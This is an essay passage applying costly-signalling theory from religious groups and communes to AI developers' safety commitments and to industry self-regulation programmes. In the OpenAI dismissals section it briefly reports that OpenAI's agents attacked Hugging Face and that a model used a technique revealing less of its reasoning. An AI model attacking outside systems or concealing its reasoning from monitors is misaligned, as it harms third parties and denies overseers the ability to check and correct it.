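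The model implies that subsidising the members of such a group can leave them no better off. In the earlier example, the smallest sacrifice that keeps free riders out is just over 6, which leaves a committed member with just under 4. If the government pays every member 4, membership becomes worth 10 to a free rider, so the group has to raise the sacrifice to just over 10. A committed member then gets just under $10 + 4 - 10 = 4$, the same as before, because the extra sacrifice cancels out the whole subsidy. Berman concluded that Israel's subsidies were largely wasted in this way. If the government instead paid 4 to everyone, whether or not they belonged, joining would be no more tempting than before and committed members would keep the money.

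The comparison with communities abroad is the best evidence for this account, because their beliefs are roughly the same but their subsidies differ. It doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that men who spend their twenties in yeshiva to avoid the army may still be there at 35 because they have no skills employers want.

### How long communes last

Communes are a natural test of the theory because a commune cannot feed itself for long if all its members shirk. Nineteenth-century Americans founded many, some religious and others based on socialist or other secular ideas. A 1973 study by Karen and G. Edward Stephan covered 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

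The anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar gap in 2000 in a sample of 200 communes. Ruffle and Sosis report that the religious communes were between two and four times as likely as secular ones to survive at each stage. In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler searched historical documents on 83 communes for rules about food, alcohol, possessions, sex, contact with outsiders and other matters, and counted the costly ones. Religious communes with more costly requirements lasted longer, but there was no measurable relationship among secular communes.

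The model had not predicted that difference, because a ban on alcohol should put off secular free riders as much as religious ones. Sosis and Bressler suggested that religious rules last because the beliefs behind them cannot be disproved. A socialist commune promises a better life in this world, so its members can see whether giving up meat is bringing it about. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued similarly that religious communes can postpone failure until the next life. There may also be a statistical reason. If few secular communes lasted long, there was little variation in their lifespans for the number of rules to explain.

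Among religious communes, longevity might partly cause strictness rather than result from it. A commune that lasts for fifty years has time to add rules, and its older members, with nowhere else to go, may accept demands that would have driven them away at the start. It also leaves more documents, so historians will find more of its rules than those of a commune that soon failed. Very strict communes that collapsed within months may have left no record. But these problems should affect secular communes too, so they can't easily explain why strictness was correlated with survival only in religious ones.

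Research on modern communes is less favourable to costly requirements. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, traced 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory to see which still existed in 2000. Of the religious communes, 86% had survived, compared with 78% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for size, age, land ownership and several other characteristics. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Joining fees and income sharing, which both impose an economic cost on members, had no significant effect.

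Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had almost invariably been wrong about religion, but their results do not support so strong a conclusion. Because of missing data, the main analysis covered only 233 communes. Its best estimates were still that being religious multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 1.5 and that charging a joining fee multiplied them by about 2. These estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, but that does not show there was none. Adjusting for age might also have hidden part of any effect of religion. If religion had helped communes survive before 1995, the religious ones would have been older by then, and they were, by about three and a half years on average.

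The study also had little information about the kind of sacrifice Iannaccone had in mind. The directory recorded fees and shared income but not dress, diet or abstinence, and Bader and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the strictness of a commune's theology. Their work is stronger evidence against the idea that religion alone keeps a commune going than against the idea that demanding rules do. It also shows how much ordinary events matter, as when one California commune closed because someone sold the land it stood on.

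### An envelope with 100 shekels

A commune's survival is weak evidence of which members cooperate, so Ruffle and Sosis studied individual members of Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally share all income equally. Sixteen kibbutzim belonged to a religious federation of Modern Orthodox Jews, and most of the others were firmly secular. They matched seven religious kibbutzim with secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of privatisation, and recruited 558 members from 18 kibbutzim in all.

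Each person played a single game at home with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. The two shared an envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25, and each decided privately how much to take. If they took more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise they kept what they had taken, and the researchers increased what was left by half and divided it equally. If one took 20 and the other 60, for example, the remaining 20 became 30, and they ended up with 35 and 75. The pair would do best by taking nothing, which would give them 75 each. But someone who expects the other to take 40 earns most by taking 60. The less a person takes, the more cooperative they are.

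Jewish law gave the researchers a useful comparison within the religious kibbutzim. Men and women both keep the dietary laws, dress modestly and rest on the Sabbath, but only men have a duty to pray in public three times a day. The average amounts taken were:

| Group | People | Shekels taken |
|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 34 | 33.1 |
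| All religious men | 108 | 29.9 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 |

Religious men took less than religious women, although the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. Men who went to synagogue every day accounted for this difference. Women's attendance was unrelated to how much they took, which makes sense if attendance is informative only when the community expects it. Secular men and women took almost the same amount, so sex alone does not explain the gap.

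*Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle 2004) reports that members of religious kibbutzim are more cooperative than members of secular ones. The unadjusted averages point slightly the other way, since religious members took about 31.8 shekels and secular members took 30.3. Ruffle and Sosis found religious men more cooperative only after adjusting for factors such as how much of their lives people had spent on the kibbutz and how much they expected their partner to take. These adjustments increased the gap between religious and secular men from 0.2 shekels to about 11, with religious men taking less. Because the result depends heavily on the choice of adjustments, the comparison between religious and secular kibbutzim is much weaker evidence than the comparison between men who pray daily and men who don't.

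The unadjusted figures also suggest a different reading, that daily prayer revealed who was cooperative without making anyone more so. Religious men as a group took about as much as secular men, but those who attended synagogue more often were more cooperative than those who attended less. The results for religious women also fit the theory poorly, because they took no less than secular women despite living with most of the same prohibitions as religious men.

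Other results favour the idea that ritual changes people. Members who had spent more of their lives on a religious kibbutz generally took more, and someone born there took almost eight shekels more than a new arrival. This pattern did not appear among men who prayed daily. Regular ritual may keep early idealism alive, or men who lose their idealism may stop going to synagogue. Ruffle and Sosis say that their results do not establish causation, and the published version of the paper allows for "either through selection or a causal relationship".

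They add that either explanation is a reason to require frequent rituals, since these would screen out people who don't cooperate. Rituals can do this only if such people can stay away or leave. If they have to remain and attend, attendance can no longer be used to identify them.

Secular kibbutzim also had costly signals. Members who worked outside the kibbutz took about six shekels less than others. They were often well-paid professionals who had to hand over their salaries, and they could have left and kept the money, so staying was a sacrifice. Members who ate more often in the communal dining hall also took slightly less. Neither behavior predicted how much members took on the religious kibbutzim, though about as many people worked outside there. On the secular kibbutzim, going to films, concerts and meetings open to the whole kibbutz did not predict it either, perhaps because members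 went only about twice a month.

This cooperation did not extend to strangers. In an earlier experiment with the same game, city residents playing each other took 35.6 shekels on average, and kibbutz members playing city residents took 35.2. Outsiders can still learn something useful from a group's customs. Wealthy New York families used to advertise in Salt Lake City for Mormon governesses, presumably because they expected a Mormon upbringing to produce trustworthy employees.

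### Displays that spread belief

In Iannaccone's model, a sacrifice affects who joins and how they spend their time, but not what anyone believes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the people watching are at least as important. *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (Henrich, 2007) begins with the problem that children and newcomers have to take most of their beliefs on trust, and some of their teachers may be lying for their own advantage.

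Natural selection should therefore have favoured learners who watch what people do as well as what they say. If a stranger says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe to eat, a sensible listener waits to see whether he eats one, since doing so would seem dangerous to him only if he doubted his own claim. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays. A priest's celibacy or a martyr's death could persuade onlookers in the same way, because few people would choose either without believing what they preached.

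The belief and the practice can then sustain each other. Adults make the sacrifice because they believe, and children who see them make it come to believe too. This can happen even if the practice doesn't benefit the group, so many different combinations of belief and practice could persist. Henrich argues that competition between groups then favours combinations that encourage cooperation. His theory explains why a leader's sacrifices might matter more than an ordinary member's, and why a religion might be harder to pass on to the next generation once its adults stop making sacrifices for it.

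Survey evidence is consistent with this. In 2017 Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester found that Americans who remembered seeing more such religious actions while growing up were more likely to believe in God. But believers may overestimate how devout their parents were, and devout parents pass on their faith in many other ways.

Henrich's displays, like most signals of commitment, need an audience, but many religions also require prayers or fasts that nobody sees. Sosis (2003) modeled how costly a ritual must be to deter free riders. The model also suggests that groups might require private rituals because people who perform them may convince themselves of the religion's teachings.

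### Devotion as the common cause

Perhaps devotion leads people both to accept burdensome rules and to help their fellow believers. The burden and the cooperation would then be correlated without either causing the other, and a less devout group that adopted stricter rules would become resentful but no more cooperative.

A 1992 experiment by John Orbell and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that private faith is enough to make people cooperate. Students in Logan, Utah, a largely Mormon town, and in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, played a game in which each could profit at the others' expense. Whether they considered themselves religious was unrelated to how they played. Mormons in Logan who went to church more often cooperated more, but churchgoing made no difference among non-Mormons there or among the students in Oregon. It seems to matter whether the people around you share the practice.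 However, calling oneself religious is a crude measure of devotion, and the most devout Mormons may also be the ones who go to church most.

A more basic objection is that the rules may not be a waste to the people who keep them. *Of Course Religious Communities Cooperate. But Maybe… (2013)* suggests that people may form religious groups for some other reason and then cooperate because they find they have common interests. It discusses research by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who tested whether people's views on sex and reproduction or their views on cooperation better predicted how religious they were. If couples join a church partly because they want to live among people who disapprove of adultery and divorce, the rules on sex are part of what they came for. Iannaccone's theory would then explain rules about hats and coffee better than rules about chastity.

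Laboratory experiments can study costly requirements without religious devotion. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues had people divide money between a private account and a group, whose members shared a multiplied return on all contributions. Participants could choose which group to join. In some groups, members lost part of each dollar they put in their private account. Suppose that contributing a dollar returns 50 cents to the giver and also benefits the others. If a dollar kept is worth a full dollar, contributing it costs the giver 50 cents, but if a dollar kept is worth only 60 cents, contributing it costs 10 cents.

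Free riders tended to avoid the groups that imposed this loss, and the loss also encouraged members to contribute more. Both parts of Iannaccone's mechanism therefore worked among people with no shared faith or history. This is the best evidence that sacrifice alone can produce cooperation, although a small loss in a laboratory is very different from a lifetime of celibacy, and the participants knew exactly what they would lose and what the group would pay them.

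## How a cost borne by a firm differs from a cost borne by a member

A man who fasts goes hungry himself, but executives who delay an AI model bear only a small part of the cost, so the delay is weaker evidence of their commitment. The studies of congregations, communes and kibbutzim did not look at companies, so applying their findings to AI developers is largely inference.

| | A member's sacrifice | A developer's cost | Basis for the contrast |
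|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The member | Owners, customers and staff | Economic theory of the firm |
| What it reveals | Something about the person | A policy that a new board or chief executive can change | Inference |
| Who gains | Fellow members | The public, including rivals | Club model for groups, inference for firms |
| What competition does | Strict groups may outlast lax ones | A firm that pays alone may lose ground | Disputed commune studies for groups, a developer's own statements for firms |
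| Wealth | Money does not excuse a member from fasting | A rich firm hardly notices a sum that would ruin a small one | Inference |
| Exit | Leaving may cost friends and family | Owners can sell their shares | Reported share sales for firms |
| How often the cost falls | Often daily or weekly | When a costly decision arises | Religious rules for groups, inference for firms |

### Who decides and who pays

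Suppose a three-month delay costs a company's shareholders $1 billion. A founder with 2% of the shares loses $20 million, and the other shareholders lose $980 million. Customers also wait longer for the product, and staff may lose bonuses. Let $C$ be the shareholders' loss, $\alpha$ the founder's share of the company, and $b$ what the delay is worth to the founder personally, perhaps in public esteem or peace of mind. A founder with full control chooses the delay if

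$$b > \alpha C.$$

Outsiders who see the delay can infer that it was worth at least $20 million to the founder, but not that the founder would have given up $1 billion for it. A hired chief executive with a fixed salary and no shares might have given up nothing by delaying.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this gap in their 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm*. What they called agency costs arise when one person acts for another whose interests differ. These costs include what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the losses that remain despite this spending. In the paper's main example, an owner who runs a company sells part of it and then spends more of its money on personal comforts, because the new shareholders bear some of the cost. A shareholder who cares only about returns may see an unprofitable safety delay as another such comfort.

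The same gap between the firm's cost and the individual's makes caution more likely, since a founder with a 2% stake bears little of the cost of a delay and can accept one that a sole owner might refuse. But it can also work against safety further down the company. A chief executive may sincerely promise two weeks of testing while the manager in charge of the tests earns a bonus for launching on time. Members who keep a dietary law avoid this problem because they carry out the commitment themselves.

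KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, on the company's November 2026 share offering, puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion and 80% of its seven founders' shares at $112 billion. The average founder's stake is therefore about $20 billion, or 1.3% of the company. If shareholders lost $1 billion, an average founder would lose about $13 million, less than a thousandth of that stake.

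### Changing owners and rare tests

The type shift problem is worse for companies than for individuals. A person who has kept strict rules for twenty years will probably be much the same next year, but a company's delay reveals the policy of whoever was in charge at the time, who may later be replaced.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because its founders have kept control. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), public shareholders will have no voice in running the company and must have faith in the founders. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Evidence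 about the seven founders' characters is therefore more useful for predicting Anthropic's conduct than similar evidence would be at most companies. Their control also means that few others could stop them if they changed their minds.

Shareholders who dislike a costly policy can leave more easily than members of a strict group can, because they can sell their shares, whereas an ultra-Orthodox father can't sell his twenty years of study. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years at the company, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A seller still bears any loss that buyers already know about, because the price will have fallen, but escapes later losses.

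When a commitment requires frequent sacrifices, observers also have more chances to catch a lapse. A man who skips prayers on 1% of days has about a 97% chance of missing at least one day in a year. A developer that would break its promise one time in ten may face only one expensive decision in a year, which gives it a 90% chance of looking reliable. But each day's prayer is a small test, and passing hundreds of them may not show what someone would do with a billion dollars at stake.

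### When rivals share the benefit

A commune can expel people who don't contribute, but a developer that prevents a disaster can't stop its rivals from benefiting. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 10 and prevents expected harm of 30, of which 5 would have fallen on the developer, 5 on a rival and 20 on everyone else. Taking the precaution leaves the developer 5 worse off and its rival 5 better off, even before any customers switch to the rival's product. An association of firms could try to reserve some benefits for developers that share the cost.

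Anthropic's statements to investors fit this reasoning. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company has an interest in saying that it can't slow down alone, so these statements are better evidence of what Anthropic plans to do than of what it could do.

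A developer can recover some of the loss if staff prefer to work for a careful company. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic presents its mission as an advantage in hiring and warns that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from that mission and damage its culture. If the precaution in the example also saved the developer 6 in recruitment and pay, its loss of 5 would become a gain of 1. Customers who paid more for safer products, or regulators who penalised careless rivals, could have the same effect.

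### Can a laboratory be a club?

The contrast between firms and members is weakest where a company's founders and staff share beliefs and make sacrifices for them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a letter to investors in which Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization." Before Anthropic existed, some of its people had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their earnings to effective causes for life. The group began in Oxford in 2009 with 23 people. Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei became its 43rd member as a student in 2010, and that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the pledge.

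Giving away a tenth of one's income every year is an instalment cost that the member pays personally. Amodei's early pledge is fairly good evidence of what he valued in 2010, when he could not have expected it to help him sell shares. The pledge is far from a perfect test of character, since Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison, was the 1,888th member. It also concerns generosity, and a generous person may still be reckless about AI.

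A laboratory that makes its staff rich will probably find it harder to keep free riders out. In the earlier example of Iannaccone's model, a sacrifice of 7 deterred free riders who valued the group at 6. If membership also brings shares worth 100, they value it at 106 and the same sacrifice no longer deters them. This applies Berman's point about subsidies to a company. Long hours and a lower salary may have screened Anthropic's first recruits, when the shares could easily have become worthless. By 2026, people would have accepted much greater sacrifices for the money alone.

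Even a committed group of colleagues may, like the kibbutz members, be more loyal to each other than to the public.

### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. World Journal reports that Amodei first announced the promise in a January 2026 essay and that the prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, with no fixed date or recipients. The promise has cost the founders little so far, although breaking it would be embarrassing. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

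If the founders keep their word, the average founder will give away about $16 billion and still have $4 billion. The gift would hardly affect how they live, but it would be evidence that they care about something besides personal wealth, because a purely selfish person would keep the $16 billion.

It is less clear that the pledge makes them more willing to delay a model. The $1 billion delay costs an average founder $13 million, of which 80% would now come out of future donations. A founder who cares only about the money they keep would lose less than $3 million, so the pledge would make delaying cheaper for them. A more admirable founder, who wants to spend the other 80% on global health or AI safety, still has reason to make it worth as much as possible, so the pledge doesn't change their choice.

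Outsiders also learn little from the pledges about how Anthropic will be run. According to World Journal, each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders cast their joint votes. Giving away the shares would therefore not increase anyone else's power over the company.

Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, at a cost to all its shareholders. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the company will own the fund outright. Unlike a charitable foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. The company says it will report on the fund's activities and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying. A later board could presumably take a different view of what benefits the public.

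### Leaving before the money arrives

People who give up shares to criticise a company bear much more of the cost themselves. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly while trying to build artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that his refusal put at risk vested shares worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth.

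After a public outcry, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost much less than he was prepared to lose. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose his shares when he refused.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and kept the shares as well. But the value of those shares is not public, and waiting might have reduced the attention he received, which came to more than 115 million views. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, although he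 criticised both companies.

A sacrifice like this shows that a person believes what they are saying, but not that they are right. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to. These statements are compatible if he thinks racing is irresponsible in itself. His resignation is therefore evidence that an insider found the race alarming, but not that Anthropic had broken a particular promise.

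Kokotajlo's case is more informative about OpenAI because of the agreement he refused to sign. By attaching a financial penalty to criticism, the company made other former employees' silence much less reassuring. Some may have had nothing to complain about, and others may have been unwilling to risk their savings.

What a company lets its remaining staff say can also be informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. If Anthropic did not penalise him, that is modest evidence that its staff can be candid, since the remark was awkward for a company about to go public.

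Departures can also change a company's type. Strict rules drive away the least committed people in Iannaccone's model, but a laboratory that neglects safety may drive away the people who care about it most. If 40 of 100 employees would object to a broken promise and 20 of them resign, objectors fall from 40% of the staff to 25%.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in May 2024, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. They had led the team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Resigning may be the most convincing protest available to someone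 in Leike's position, but it also means the company loses someone who would object.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Early reports said the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

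Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni had been pressing for an industry agreement against designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom METR later hired to help with its inquiry. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt and the researchers all deny leaking anything.

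The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he objects that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says it fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and that she reported the mistake immediately.

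OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

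The researchers' firing is weak evidence of their sincerity, because they do not seem to have expected it. They say they were working within the company's norms. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers' months of arguing for outside scrutiny are better evidence of what they cared about.

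The public facts don't show whether OpenAI's dismissals were punishment for criticism or a response to a serious breach. A company punishing critics would deny it, cite its confidentiality rules and keep the details private, but a company that had discovered a serious breach might do the same. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the researchers' letter, which asked it to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, bring in outside auditors and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

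He is inclined to doubt OpenAI because of its record. In 2024 it fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for an alleged leak. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reports Aschenbrenner's account that he had warned board members about poor security and had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, so this case is also disputed.

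The dismissals may discourage OpenAI's remaining staff from talking to outsiders even if they were justified. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an employee would lose $5 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that a permitted conversation with an auditor will get her dismissed. The conversation then has an expected cost of $100,000. Clear rules could bring that cost close to zero without reducing the penalty for a real leak. The researchers' letter asked for such rules, and Mowshowitz regards them as an important early test of the company.

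*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has since described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, so that has not happened yet. But auditors also need employees who will talk to them, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to.

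## Industry programmes that firms join

A developer that spends money on safety cannot stop its rivals from sharing the benefit. An industry programme gives firms that pay to join the right to tell customers, neighbours and regulators that they are members, which rivals outside the programme cannot do. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash used this idea to explain why companies adopt environmental rules that the law does not require. They treated a programme's good reputation as a club good, which members share and outsiders cannot use.

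A programme's name works like a brand. A town council may be unable to tell which of two chemical plants is more careful, but it can see which one belongs to a programme that requires care. If membership costs careful firms less because they already meet most of the requirements, joining is a costly signal of the kind Spence described.

### How membership loses its meaning

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three threats to such programmes. Careless firms may join to hide their carelessness, members may shirk after joining, and firms that stay outside may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Careless members probably damage the programme's reputation most, because outsiders who discover them will trust the other members less.

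Suppose membership is worth $V$ to a careless firm. Complying with the programme's rules would cost it $k$, while pretending to comply costs only $f$. Auditors catch a pretender with probability $d$, and the programme then expels it before it gets any benefit. The firm earns $V - k$ by complying and $(1-d)V - f$ by pretending, so it does better by complying if

$$dV > k - f.$$

If membership is worth 10, compliance costs 6 and pretending costs 1, a firm will comply only if auditors catch more than half of all pretenders. If outsiders then learn that many members are careless and the value of membership falls to 5, no amount of auditing will make the firm comply, because compliance costs more than membership is worth. The firm will still join and pretend unless auditors catch at least 80% of pretenders. Weak enforcement can therefore get worse by itself, since each pretender lowers the value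 of membership, which makes expulsion, unlike a fine, less of a threat.

Potoski and Prakash judge a programme's enforcement by whether it requires outside audits, publishes the results and punishes violators. A programme that does all three has what they call a strong sword.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later, the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to follow. Jennifer Nash explains that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. Associations in other industries have little reason to make demands of their members, since firms can get many of the benefits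 of lobbying without joining.

The best-known test of the programme is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by King and Lenox. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report their releases of listed chemicals to the government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) gives the sample as 1,500 companies.

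Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Members reported their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

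Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. They followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Because firms choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members could confuse the effect of membership with existing differences between them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted each firm's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which should influence the firm's decision without affecting pollution at the plant being studied.

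They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample fell by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. Membership may have had this effect by reassuring regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the firm. The estimate would be wrong if a factor shared by all of a firm's plants, such as careless management, affected both the firm's decision to join and its pollution.

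Responsible Care seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In 2013 they published an estimate that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. An explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Firms therefore have more reason to follow good advice on accidents, even when nobody enforces it. If the same is true of AI, developers will cooperate more readily to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent harms that fall mainly on the public.

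The association required every member to obtain outside certification from 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' facilities with those at similar facilities elsewhere, before and after the change, using records from 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. But it is hard to say how much certification helped, because it was only one of several reforms. According to The Duke Chronicle, the association had said by 2002 that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme. Any of these changes could have contributed to a fall in accidents after 2005. More generally, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a split between scholars who are convinced that voluntary programmes are quite effective at reducing pollution and others who are equally convinced that they are useless or worse.

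### Does expulsion keep out poor performers?

In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes to see whether they attracted the worst polluters in their industries. They concluded that programmes avoided this only if they had explicit sanctions for members that broke the rules. Responsible Care had the problem, but the forestry industry's programme, whose association had expelled companies for not taking part, did not. This is what the club theory predicts, because a firm that does not intend to comply has less reason to join if it expects the association to expel it publicly. However, four programmes are too few to establish a general rule, and the industries differ in many other ways.

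*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care from the Criminology Research Council, argues that willing firms may comply with a code only if someone forces the minority of free riders to follow it too. Otherwise, careful firms bear costs that their competitors avoid.

A programme can also improve an industry's reputation without improving its conduct. Michael Barnett and Andrew King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices after Responsible Care began. If a programme that attracted heavier polluters reassured investors, then membership in a well-known programme is weak evidence that a firm is careful.

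### ISO 14001

The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 1996. It requires a company to set environmental targets, assign responsibility for them, train its staff and review the results, but it does not limit how much the company may pollute. An outside auditor, chosen and paid by the company, certifies that the company's management system meets the standard. The company does not have to publish the audit, so Potoski and Prakash describe the programme's "sword", their term for its monitoring and enforcement, as weak.

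They nevertheless found that certification was associated with better conduct. In one 2005 paper, covering about 3,700 American facilities, certified facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act. In another, covering more than 3,000, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. In both, they tried to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

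It is hard to be sure that they succeeded. This matters less to a customer choosing between suppliers, who only needs to know whether certified factories are cleaner, whatever the reason. It matters more to a government hoping that the standard will reduce pollution, which needs to know whether certification changes what factories do.

An audit can matter even without publication or fines, partly because it creates an internal record of problems that managers may find awkward to ignore. The cost of setting up the system may also deter firms that have no use for it. Responsible Care lacked outside audits during the period King and Lenox studied, which might explain some of the difference between the programmes.

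### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

Advocates of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. They feared that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

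INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, usually for two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a poorly run utility has to face peers whose businesses that utility is endangering.

Poor performance also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law makes reactor owners share liability more directly. If the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, the owner of every other large reactor must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

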